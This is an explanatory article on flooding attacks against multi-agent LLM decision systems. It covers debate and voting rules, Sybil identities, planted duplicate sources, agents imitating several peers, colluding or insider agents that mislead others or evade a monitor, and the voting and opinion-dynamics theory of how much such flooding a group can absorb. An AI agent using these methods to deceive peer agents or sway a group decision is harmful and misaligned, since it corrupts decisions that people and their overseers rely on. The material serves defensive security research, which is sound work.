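# Flooding attacks on the collective decisions of language-model agents

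## What flooding is and how groups of agents reach decisions

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to receive messages, keep a role or a memory, and produce answers or actions. Developers often run such agents in groups, where they examine the same question, read one another's answers and deliver a single decision. In a flooding attack, an attacker tries to shift that decision by supplying many misleading messages, many copies of one piece of evidence or many fake participants.

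Groups of this kind are multi-agent systems, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. The shared environment matters because a web page that every agent consults can carry an attack just as well as a message can.

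### Debate and the three ways to end it

Suppose a company asks five agents whether a software package from a public repository is safe to install. The package is malicious, and its installer copies passwords. Four agents find the code that does this and answer "unsafe". The fifth misses it and answers "safe". All five, including the one that is wrong, are honest agents, meaning that they try to answer correctly and no attacker controls them.

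In multi-agent debate, agents revise their first answers after reading each other's. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) used the usual protocol, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2024. Three agents answer independently and then revise over several rounds. In each round, every agent receives the question and the others' answers from the previous round, then writes a new answer, which may repeat its old one. All agents finish a round before the next begins. In the package case, the fifth agent would read about the password code, look again and probably change its answer. It might also change its answer without looking again, simply because the four others disagree. This tendency to move towards the answer most others appear to hold is called conformity. The final answer alone does not show whether the agent looked again or conformed.

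The group then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the agents' answers into one decision. *Empirical Cumulative Distribution Function Clustering for LLM-based Agent System Analysis* (2026) lists the typical choices as majority voting, voting weighted by confidence, and an extra agent that judges and consolidates the responses. If we count both kinds of voting as one method and separate judging from consolidating, there are three ways to reach a decision.

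**Voting.** A program counts the final answers and returns the most common one, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls the mode of the answer distribution. "Unsafe" wins by four to one. The program ignores the agents' reasons and gives each answer the same weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Beyond Majority Voting* because agents differ in quality and their errors are often correlated.

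In **judging**, another model reads the candidate answers and chooses one. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the judge has instructions to pick the single best candidate, or the closest one if all are wrong. No rule requires such a judge to follow a four-to-one majority, so "safe" could win if the fifth agent wrote the most convincing report.

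**Synthesis.** A model composes its own answer from everything the agents wrote. *CONCAT* (2026) makes a model the top decision-maker and asks it to summarise the others' opinions, find errors and give the final answer. For the package, it might conclude that the library is usable once someone removes the installer, an answer none of the five proposed. In both synthesis and judging, one model reads everything and decides, so the two are nearly the same when the only permitted answers are "safe" and "unsafe".

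That reader can also fail. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of agents that agree too readily, found that debaters and judges each contribute their own failures.

### Three places where quantity enters

Now let the package's author try to get it installed. He has three openings.

The attacker can add to the text that the agents read. If the discussion is open to comments, for example, he could post thirty explaining why the password code is harmless. He has no vote, but if the comments persuade two of the four honest agents that found the code to change their votes, "safe" wins by three to two, even though the votes are counted correctly.

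Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, come close to testing the effect of volume alone. Their "representative agent" reads the answers and reasons of five peers and then gives the final answer. They made one of the five peers an adversary and lengthened its argument in steps from one sentence to three paragraphs, keeping the number of participants fixed. The representative's accuracy fell as the argument grew. However, a longer argument usually contains more reasons as well as more words, so volume may not explain the whole drop.

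The author can also add to the participants that the program counts. He registers four extra accounts, each of which votes "safe". The result is now five to four for installing the package, and every honest agent has voted exactly as before. Such accounts are Sybil identities: false participants that a single attacker creates or imitates. The idea comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, where Douceur pointed out, as *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) recounts, that one entity with many identities can control a substantial fraction of a system. *The security of the Coordicide* (2022), which deals with distributed ledgers, draws the consequence for voting: without protection, an adversary can take control simply by creating identities. Better reasoning by the honest agents offers little help, beyond widening the margin that the attacker must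 overcome. (How wide a margin each voting rule can guarantee is a matter for theory.)

Finally, he can plant many copies of a false claim in a source that all the agents consult. For example, he writes one false security audit and publishes it on twenty sites. Each agent searches on its own and finds what look like several independent reports that the package is clean. Honest votes change again, this time possibly before the agents have communicated, and they change together. The *Auditing* paper models correlated errors with a hidden variable that, when active, raises the probability that many agents give the same wrong answer. In the paper, the variable represents biases that agents share, for example through similar training, but a planted source could have the same effect.

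These openings need different remedies, and checking identities closes only the second. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a study of how to select arguments in deliberative polls, assumes in its experiments that authentication works and nobody votes twice. A coalition of up to a quarter of the participants controls only what its members write, where they link and when they act. It can still flood the poll by having its members write at every turn, repeat the same pair of labels and link to the most endorsed items. A second coalition writes and links just as often but varies its labels, which separates the effect of repeating labels from the effect of posting often.

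Judges and synthesisers don't count ballots, so invented participants can affect them only through the text they add. That text can change the judge's or synthesiser's own answer, making the decision wrong even when all five honest reports stay the same.

Some attacks on debate mix the openings too. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-Spear*, had a compromised agent write one message in the format of several agents' solutions, so that its readers took it for several independent opinions. They describe the group's safety margin as

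e = (agents with the correct answer) − (agents with a wrong answer or abnormal behaviour),

and *L* imitated agents reduce it to e − L. In the package case e is 3, so four imitations bring it to −1. But these participants exist only inside a message. A program that takes one answer from each real agent would still count one, and the decision moves only if honest agents believe in the invented majority and conform to it. The formula looks like ballot-stuffing, while the mechanism is persuasion by apparent numbers.

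### Attacks that resemble flooding

A single persuasive liar can badly mislead a group without a crowd. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), one insider, a legitimate member of the debate, lowered accuracy from about 69% to 25%. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a chatroom for sixteen rounds and asked each honest agent for its private answer in a separate call. With no attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended on the false answer. One attacker that kept asserting it raised that to 44.8%, and three attackers raised it to 60.5%.

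Huang and colleagues also paired one attacker with one honest agent. The attacker wrote half of all messages, compared with a tenth in the larger group, yet the false answer took hold about equally often on the same items (45.6% in pairs and 39.3% in groups, a difference that was not statistically significant). The attacker's share of the conversation therefore seems to have mattered little. Repetition may have mattered more, because the attacker spoke sixteen times in both settings, once per round. This makes it hard to draw a clear line between a persistent liar and a flood. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sets a low threshold for a flood, distinguishing a "seeded" attack by one compromised agent from a "coordinated" one in which two agents support each other's false claim.

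An attacker may instead aim for overload, sending so much material or causing so much disagreement that the group decides nothing. The malicious agent in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) tries only to keep the others from settling on a common position. *GroupGuard* (2026) sorts attacks by colluding agents in a similar way. One type feigns unanimity to create pressure to conform, another discredits a chosen agent, and a third spreads distrust until the decision process stalls. Feigned unanimity counts as flooding, but stalling does not, even if it takes as many messages. The same attack can attempt both, as Cui and Du's does when it tries to keep a debate from ending and to make its answer wrong. The distinction also depends on what happens after a deadlock. If the company installs any package on which its agents cannot agree, an attacker can get a package installed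 by preventing a decision.

The word "flooding" causes some confusion. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, use it for the wide spread of a false claim from one altered agent. This sense describes an outcome, and the attacker need not send many messages to produce it.

The established category closest to flooding is the swarm attack. In their survey, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use this name for coordinated fleets of agents that pool their resources to overwhelm a target, and they trace it to two older practices. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many weak machines overload a server with traffic. In brigading, organised groups of users or bots flood voting and moderation systems to promote or suppress content. Brigading is much the closer parallel, since the attacker wants the vote to take place and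 to come out a certain way. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect adaptive agents to make brigades larger and harder to recognise, with members that vary their output and look for new weaknesses as they go.

The survey's category is broader than flooding. It includes swarms in which each member extracts a harmless fragment of information and the attacker assembles the secret. It also includes swarms with no attacker, as when a coordinating agent with a badly specified goal directs others into disruptive activity. The survey openly anticipates threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that have not yet been widely observed. It gives good reason to study coordinated vote flooding but does not measure how well such flooding works on language-model agents.

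### What the attacker controls and what counts as success

Studies of these attacks usually assume a fairly weak attacker. In *GroupGuard*, the malicious agents see the public conversation and can mislead the others in natural language, but cannot read private prompts, alter code or rewrite the record. Huang and colleagues' attacker only posts messages. Cui and Du's attacker plants instructions in outside material that some agents read, and takes over fewer than a third of the group. Ju and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, with full access to one agent's parameters before it joins. Flooding in general requires only that the attacker can write something the agents will read or register something the program will count. The attacker has no access to the honest agents' parameters or the counting procedure. When several participants are hostile, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend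 assuming that one adversary controls them all, which is the usual worst-case assumption in computer security.

Definitions of success vary more. The most direct measure is whether the group's decision changes, from "unsafe" to "safe" in the package case, but many experiments measure how many honest agents change their answers, and the two results can differ. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), one malicious agent joined a group discussing news articles. Its misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the group's final outputs, but only 37.4% of the normal agents included it in their own conclusions. Either figure could be reported as the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal. *Persuasion from Within* also uses a stricter test, which requires that a monitor fail to identify the insider. The attack passed this test in 68.5% of debates.

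### Adding messages and replacing them

How an experiment introduces misleading messages affects what its result means. An addition design keeps all the honest messages and adds misleading ones, so the reader receives the five honest reports on the package plus five false ones. A replacement design swaps honest messages for misleading ones within a fixed total, so three false reports leave only two honest ones.

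Experiments often replace honest agents with adversaries because this keeps the group size constant. Ko and colleagues' main experiment varied the number of adversaries from none to five among five peers. Most of their models withstood one or two adversaries, and accuracy collapsed at three. But by then the representative agent had lost three honest peers, so the collapse could come from a majority for the wrong answer, the loss of honest support, or both.

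Nilayam and colleagues measured how much this can matter by comparing three panels of three agents on hard mathematics problems: three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, two copies with an honest agent built on a different model, and two copies with a hostile agent built on that same different model. They recorded how often the honest agents' changes of answer ended in a wrong answer. The rate was 89.1% with three copies, 35.2% when the third agent was the honest one and 90.0% when it was the hostile one. Replacing the honest third agent with the hostile one therefore raised the rate by 54.8 points. Losing the honest agent's help accounted for 53.9 of those points, and the hostile agent's influence beyond the three-copy baseline accounted for only 0.9.

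That split probably makes the honest agents look more resistant to the attacker than they are, because a rate that starts at 89% has little room to rise, as Nilayam and colleagues note. The honest agents' final accuracy, which was 42%, 71% and 22% for the same three panels, gives a different split, with 29 points of lost help and 20 of damage. Even the 20 points do not cleanly measure the effect of adding a hostile agent, since it replaced an honest copy. The study also does not measure the effect of volume, because the hostile agent had the same length limit as the others.

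*MAD-Spear* mainly uses an addition design, in which the attacker adds imitated agents while the honest messages remain. In its combined version, the attacker also intercepts messages between agents. Honest support then falls as false support grows, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of adding false support.

Adding five messages makes the material longer, raises the number of wrong voices and raises their share of the total, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) shows why the share matters. An attack through one manipulated agent tended to weaken as the group grew, but when the share of agents running the targeted model was held at one third, the attack spread more strongly among fifteen agents than among three. Changing the balance of voices also doesn't always have the expected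 effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) surrounded a model with seven wrong peers and then made one of them correct. In Asch's experiments with people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Across twelve language models, average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%.

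## How much flooding each voting rule can absorb in theory

The attacker in the package example needed four false votes to overturn an honest lead of three. In any majority vote where the right answer leads by m honest votes, up to m − 1 false votes change nothing, m produce a tie, and m + 1 reverse the decision. But nobody knows m before the vote. It depends on how often the agents are right and whether they tend to be wrong about the same things.

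### Majority votes

The oldest tool for estimating that lead is Condorcet's jury theorem. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) sets it out, the theorem assumes that agents choose between two answers, decide independently, and all have the same probability p of being right, with p above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of agents and approaches 1. (The steady rise holds for odd-sized groups, which cannot tie.)

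With nine such agents and p = 0.7, the majority is right when at least five of them are, which happens with probability 0.901. If an attacker adds two votes for the wrong answer, the right answer needs six of the eleven votes, and all six must come from the nine honest agents. The probability that at least six of the nine are right is 0.730.

| False votes | Total votes | Correct votes needed from the nine | Probability that the majority is right |
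|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 0.730 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 0.463 |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 0.196 |

Two false votes remove most of what the group gained over a single agent, and four make it worse than a coin toss.

For large groups there is a simple limit. Among n honest agents, about pn vote for the right answer and (1 − p)n for the wrong one. Adding f false votes to the wrong side leaves the right answer ahead as long as

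pn > (1 − p)n + f, which means f < (2p − 1)n.

With p = 0.7, the group can absorb up to 0.4n false votes, or about 29% of all votes cast. Even agents that never err can absorb only just under n false votes, because beyond that point the attacker's votes outnumber theirs.

A larger group makes the limit sharper. With 900 honest agents instead of nine, 200 false votes (the same proportion as two against nine) do almost no harm, while 400 leave the majority right only about 7% of the time. Adding honest agents therefore helps greatly if the attacker's votes stay below the limit, but it makes the wrong result more certain if the attacker can add votes in proportion and stay above it.

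False votes also distort how much confidence a tally seems to justify. If votes are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), a formula that appears in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026). With p = 0.7 and fourteen advisers, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. Suppose nine honest agents with the same p split 6–3 for the right answer, which justifies about 93% confidence. Six false votes for the wrong answer then put it ahead 9–6. The lead is again three, so someone who treats all fifteen votes as independent will be about 93% confident in the wrong answer.

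An attacker with no votes can do comparable damage by changing what the agents believe. If misleading text lowers each agent's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.45, the majority of nine is right with probability 0.379, which is worse than the effect of four false votes. When accuracy is below one half, the jury theorem implies that a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer, and with 101 such agents the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Misleading text and false votes also reinforce each other. Comments that lower accuracy only from 0.7 to 0.6 still leave most honest agents correct in a large group, but they cut the number of false votes the group can absorb from 0.4n to 0.2n.

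### Means and medians

When a group has to agree on a number, the choice between the mean and the median matters a great deal. Suppose five honest agents estimate that a repair will take 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 hours. The mean and the median are both 10. The attacker then submits copies of the estimate 100.

| Copies of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 11 |
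| 4 | 50 | 12 |
| 5 | 55 | 56 |
| 6 | 59.1 | 100 |

Under the mean, an attacker can produce any result with one false estimate. If five honest estimates sum to 50, he can make the mean 20 by submitting 70, because (50 + 70)/6 = 20. The median depends only on how many estimates lie on each side of it, so submitting a million has the same effect as submitting 100. The median stays within the range of the honest estimates as long as they outnumber the false ones.

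The median can still move within the range of honest estimates, so it offers less protection when those estimates are further apart. Four copies of 100 moved the median from 10 to 12, the highest honest estimate. If that estimate had been 40, the median would have moved to 40.

### Near-copies of the options

An attacker who can neither vote nor persuade may still be able to propose answers. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins three to two. The attacker then proposes B′, a near-copy of B that every voter ranks just below B. The first three voters now rank the options A, B, B′, and the other two rank them B, B′, A.

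Under the Borda rule, a first place among three options earns two points, a second place one point and a third place none. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and wins, and B′ gets 2. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, but the two voters who prefer B now rank the copy above A, which increases B's lead over A on each of their ballots from one point to two.

Under plurality, where each voter names one option and the most-named option wins, a near-copy takes votes from the option it resembles. Suppose A beats B by four votes to three. If a near-copy of A draws two of A's four supporters, B wins with three votes, against two for A and two for the copy. So the attacker would copy his own option in a Borda count and his opponent's in a plurality vote. Language-model agents that write free-form answers could split a vote this way without any attacker, if the program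 counts "unsafe" and "unsafe without a sandbox" as different answers.

Comparing the options in pairs removes both problems in these examples, since A still beats B three to two in the first and four to three in the second. However, pairwise comparison does not protect against false voters.

### Rules that make extra votes useless

*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies a desirable property called false-name-proofness, which means that no agent ever benefits from casting additional votes under extra identities, whatever the others do. Majority rule does not have this property, as the four false accounts in the package example show.

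Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove that no deterministic voting rule can be false-name-proof and also satisfy participation and neutrality. Participation means that nobody does worse by voting than by staying away, and neutrality means that the rule treats all options alike, so that swapping their names swaps the result.

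In a vote between two options, a voter might add a second identity that casts the same ballot. By false-name-proofness, the extra ballot cannot improve the result for that voter, and by participation, it cannot make the result worse. The result therefore stays the same, so it can depend only on which opinions occur, not on how many voters hold them. A vote of a hundred to one must then have the same result as a vote of one to one. Swapping the names of the two options leaves a one-to-one vote unchanged, so the winner must stay the same. But neutrality requires the winner to change, so no winner can meet both requirements.

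The result is strong because it covers even the crudest cheat, someone who only repeats his own ballot. Earlier work usually ruled out cheats who could also submit ballots different from their own.

Adding randomness avoids the contradiction, but the resulting rule makes little use of the votes. If extra votes are free, Wagman and Conitzer's best rule for two options is to choose an option if it gets every vote and otherwise to toss a coin, even when the votes split a hundred to one. An attacker gains nothing from a second identity under this rule because a single dissenting vote already forces the coin toss. If every other vote is "unsafe", one "safe" vote raises a malicious package's chance of installation from zero to one half.

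Better rules exist if each extra vote costs something. Let c be that cost, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have at least one vote, Wagman and Conitzer give the leading option a probability of

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

An extra vote then raises the attacker's chance of winning by at most c and costs him c, so he gains nothing. With c = 0.15, a four-to-one result gives the leader a 0.95 probability of winning. Because the rule picks the winner at random only when the lead is below 1/(2c) votes, it almost always picks the honest majority's choice in a large electorate.

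A small c is a serious obstacle for open systems. If an account costs ten cents and the attack is worth 1,000 dollars, c is 0.0001, and the rule leaves the decision partly to chance whenever the lead is below 5,000 votes. The rule also fails when allies share the cost of extra votes. In a two-to-two tie with c = 0.15, two allies who each buy one more vote raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also derive a rule that withstands such coalitions, but with c = 0.1 and each option preferred by between one third and two thirds of voters, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows.

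Different fields make different assumptions about how much identities cost. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, observe that most research on false names sets the cost at zero for everyone, whereas research on Sybil attacks makes identities cheap for one attacker and impossible for all others. They also show that a small cost can easily fail to deter people from creating extra identities. In their example, participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities they hold, each identity costs 0.1, and other people hold three. A participant earns 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two.

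### Favouring the status quo

The company could also give up neutrality and install a package only if every agent votes "safe". False "safe" votes then can't get a malicious package installed if even one honest agent votes "unsafe". The nine agents from before would all miss the malicious code in only about 2 of 100,000 cases. But they would all vote "safe" on a harmless package only 4% of the time, and a single hostile agent could block every package.

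Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, look for a less drastic rule. They separate two goals. Safety means that Sybil identities cannot change the status quo against the will of the honest voters. Liveness means that honest voters can change it against the will of the Sybils. Their rule adopts a proposal only if it wins more than 1/2 + s/2 of all votes, where s is the share of Sybils among all voters.

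This is safe even if every Sybil votes for the proposal. The Sybils supply a share s, so the honest voters must supply more than (1 − s)/2, which is more than half of the honest voters. Any lower threshold would be unsafe, because the Sybils could pass a proposal with slightly less than half of the honest voters.

For liveness, the worst case is that every Sybil votes against a change. The honest voters then supply at most 1 − s of the votes, which exceeds the required 1/2 + s/2 only if s is below one third. If s is one third or more, the Sybils can block every change.

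Suppose three Sybils join the nine honest agents, so that s is one quarter and a package needs eight of the twelve votes. If the package is malicious and the Sybils support it, it passes only if at least five honest agents err. The probability of this is about 0.10, the same as for a majority vote with no attack. Under a simple majority of seven votes, four honest errors would be enough, and the probability would be 0.27. The higher threshold also makes it harder to approve a harmless package that the Sybils oppose. At least eight of the nine honest agents must then be right, which happens only 20% of the time. With six Sybils the threshold rises to eleven votes, so the honest agents cannot pass a package the Sybils oppose, even if all nine agree.

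The rule guarantees only that the outcome matches the honest majority's opinion. If misleading text has convinced five of the nine agents, the agents will install the malicious package even though the rule works as designed.

It also depends on knowing s, the share of Sybils. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters to estimate s, then adding a margin. That is reasonable where registration is slow, but an attacker who can create accounts after the check can make the estimate obsolete.

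Abstention weakens the protection further. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) describe three honest voters who want the status quo and two Sybils who want change. If two honest voters stay away, the Sybils win by two to one. For agents, a crash or an unreadable answer has the same effect as staying away. Meir and colleagues respond by adding virtual votes for the status quo. Two such votes change the result to three to two against change. They prove that no rule can achieve a better trade-off between safety and liveness when any honest voters might be absent.

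Virtual votes can protect a median too. In the repair example, suppose the current plan allows 9 hours and the attacker submits four copies of 100. Adding four virtual estimates of 9 brings the total to thirteen values, with a median of 10, the same as the honest median. If the attacker submits four zeros instead, the median is 9, so the plan doesn't change.

All this requires a status quo option. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every ballot should include one, because otherwise whoever writes the ballot can force a change. In an example they recount, four of nine voters put proposal c first, three put a first, two put b first, and all nine rank the status quo second. Plurality chooses c, although five of the nine prefer the status quo. In a vote on whether to install a package, "do not install" is an obvious default. A question of fact, such as whether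 a news report is true, has no status quo, so the designer has to decide what happens when no answer clears the threshold.

### Byzantine agreement

So far, one trusted program has counted the votes. When the agents instead exchange answers and each keeps its own tally, a hostile agent can give different answers to different agents, which is worse than voting wrongly. An agent that may behave in any way, including this way, is called a Byzantine agent.

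Suppose two agents, Ann and Bob, are honest and a third, Carl, is hostile. Carl tells Ann "safe" and Bob "unsafe". When Bob tells Ann that Carl answered "unsafe", she cannot tell whether Carl gave them different answers or Bob is misreporting him. Adding a fourth agent, Dora, who is also honest, solves this problem. Ann, Bob and Dora can pool the three answers Carl gave them, take the most common one, and all record the same answer for Carl.

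The general condition for reaching agreement among N agents, of which f are Byzantine, is

N ≥ 3f + 1.

The factor of 3 can be derived from the number of answers an agent can safely wait for. The f hostile agents may never send any, so an agent has to act after hearing from N − f. But the missing answers may be from honest agents that are slow, in which case f of the answers it has received are from hostile agents. The other N − 2f answers are honest and must outnumber the f false ones, so N must exceed 3f. This condition applies when agents cannot prove to one another who sent what, or when messages can be delayed without limit. If messages are signed and delivered promptly, agreement is possible with more hostile agents.

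Nine honest agents can therefore reach agreement despite four Byzantine ones, since 13 = 3 × 4 + 1. This means that all the honest agents end with the same decision. The condition restricts what they decide only if they all start with the same answer, which they must then keep. With p = 0.7, nine agents start out unanimous only about 4% of the time. Otherwise, "safe" and "unsafe" both count as successful agreement. If the agents adopt whatever most of the thirteen reported, four hostile agents leave them with the right answer only 46% of the time, as in the jury calculation. If all nine have read the same false audit, they will agree on its conclusion even with no hostile agent present.

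Shahaf and colleagues point out that their rule and Byzantine agreement have the same threshold of one third. An attacker who can register new identities can exceed it, so both guarantees hold only where something else limits the number of identities.

### Correlated errors

The jury calculations assumed that honest agents err independently. Agents that run on similar models or read the same sources don't err independently, so the group has fewer independent opinions than members. The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the dependent ones.

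Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives it from a simple model. Several agents read one document and estimate a quantity. Each estimate contains an error that comes from the document, which all of them share, and an error of the agent's own. Averaging k estimates divides the variance of the agents' own errors by k but leaves the document's error untouched. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which here equals the shared part of the variance divided by the total. The k estimates are then worth

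k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Twenty agents with ρ = 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9. However many agents join, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. With ρ = 1, every agent repeats the same estimate, and any number of them counts as one.

The formula is exact when errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations, but only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, each right with probability 0.65. At a correlation of 0.3, the three reports are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

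Bara checked what happens to a statistical program that ignores the dependence. More than 20,000 calls to a small language model produced estimates of fictional companies' revenues from short memos. The program pooled the estimates as if they were independent and reported intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. With one estimate per company they did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the figure was 26%. (Whether language models themselves discount dependent evidence is a separate, experimental question.)

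To apply the discount, a reader must know which reports depend on one another, and may not be able to tell from the reports. Bara proves this with two matching reports, each right with probability 0.7. Their shared answer is right with probability 0.7 if one copies the other and 0.845 if they are independent. The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, so any rule that uses only their content and reliability will be off by at least about 0.07 in one of them. A reader faces the same problem with the twenty sites that carry the false security audit. Similar wording may be a clue, but honest reports can resemble each other and copies can be reworded.

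Measurements suggest that language models' errors are highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and a panel of any size with that correlation could not exceed about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so a unanimous vote deserves much less confidence than the jury theorem implies. Giving more accurate models more weight hardly helped.

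Some of this correlation may come from the task. On ambiguous sentences, several models may share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected, and Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree. But the effective number was similar on two other sets of language questions (2.35 and 2.48).

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors tend to occur on the same cases, even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes, unlike the independent voters in the jury theorem. But correlated errors don't always make a group easier to flood. As a made-up example, suppose agents are right with probability 0.8 on four fifths of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, so that their average accuracy is still 0.7. Without an attacker, a large group gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so its accuracy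 is 80% instead of nearly 100%. On the questions it gets right, however, it can absorb up to 0.6n false votes, compared with 0.4n for independent agents. With 0.5n false votes, the correlated group is still right 80% of the time, while the independent group is almost never right.

With more than two options, it also matters whether agents make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (13% expected by chance). More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when their companies and architectures differed. These figures are rates of agreement among wrong answers, so they cannot serve as ρ in the formula.

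Honest agents' errors affect how many false votes an attacker needs. In a plurality vote, an attacker who backs one wrong answer succeeds once it gets more votes than the right one. If 70% of a large group of n honest agents are right and the other 30% spread evenly over three wrong answers, the vote can absorb up to 0.6n false votes. If the 30% all choose the same wrong answer and the attacker backs it, the limit falls to 0.4n.

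## Models of agents who influence each other before deciding

The voting calculations assumed that every honest agent's answer was fixed before the count. In a debate, agents read one another's messages first, so an attacker can change several honest answers, and the agents that change can then mislead others. Opinion-dynamics models, which researchers first built to describe groups of people, reduce this process to a few numbers per agent. We can use them to work out when a second or a tenth attacker has any effect beyond that of the first.

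### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

DeGroot's model of 1974 is the simplest. Each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees. In 1990 Friedkin and Johnsen added a permanent pull towards each agent's starting view. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the Friedkin–Johnsen model to language-model agents under attack. They write b_i(t) for agent i's opinion after round t and s_i for its starting view. In the package example, the opinion could be the probability that the agent gives to "safe". The next opinion is

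b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)].

An agent's stubbornness, γ_i, is the share of each new opinion that comes from its starting view. The trust weight w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to neighbour j, and each agent's trust weights add up to 1. The parameter α_i measures how firmly agent i holds its current opinion. An attacker has γ_i = 1, so it always repeats its starting view.

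Suppose five honest agents start out certain that the package is unsafe (opinion 0) and one attacker stays at 1. Let γ be 0.2 and α be 0 for the honest agents, and let each of them trust the five others equally. After one round, every honest agent's opinion is 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16. In the second round, the attacker influences each honest agent both directly and through its four honest peers, who are now at 0.16, so each honest agent's opinion rises to 0.26. The opinions then rise more slowly and level off at 0.44.

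The same reasoning works for n honest agents and m attackers. In the long run all the honest agents hold one opinion, x, and each of them reads m attackers at 1 and n − 1 honest peers at x. Therefore

x = (1 − γ) × [m + (n − 1)x] / (m + n − 1),

and solving for x gives

x = (1 − γ)m / [m + γ(n − 1)].

For five honest agents, the long-run opinion is:

| Attackers | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
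| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

If each honest agent votes "safe" once its opinion passes 0.5, then agents with no stubbornness lose to a single attacker, and agents with γ = 0.5 never lose, however many attackers there are. Numbers decide the outcome only between these extremes, where the attack needs

m > γ(n − 1)/(1 − 2γ).

Persuading the honest agents takes two attackers when γ = 0.2 and nine when γ = 0.4. The honest agents in this example are identical, so they all cross 0.5 together, and with γ = 0.2 the second attacker turns their unanimous right vote into a unanimous wrong one. Outvoting five correct agents without persuading any of them would take six false votes. Persuasion takes fewer attackers than outvoting when γ is below about one third.

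Numbers also affect speed, which matters because debates usually stop after a few rounds. With γ = 0, one attacker among five honest agents needs four rounds to push them past 0.5, while two attackers need only two. A three-round debate would therefore survive one attacker and fail against two, even though either would win in the end. (A positive α slows the agents further. If γ is also positive, it strengthens their starting views as well: γ = 0.2 with α = 0.5 leads to the same end point as γ = 0.33 with α = 0.)

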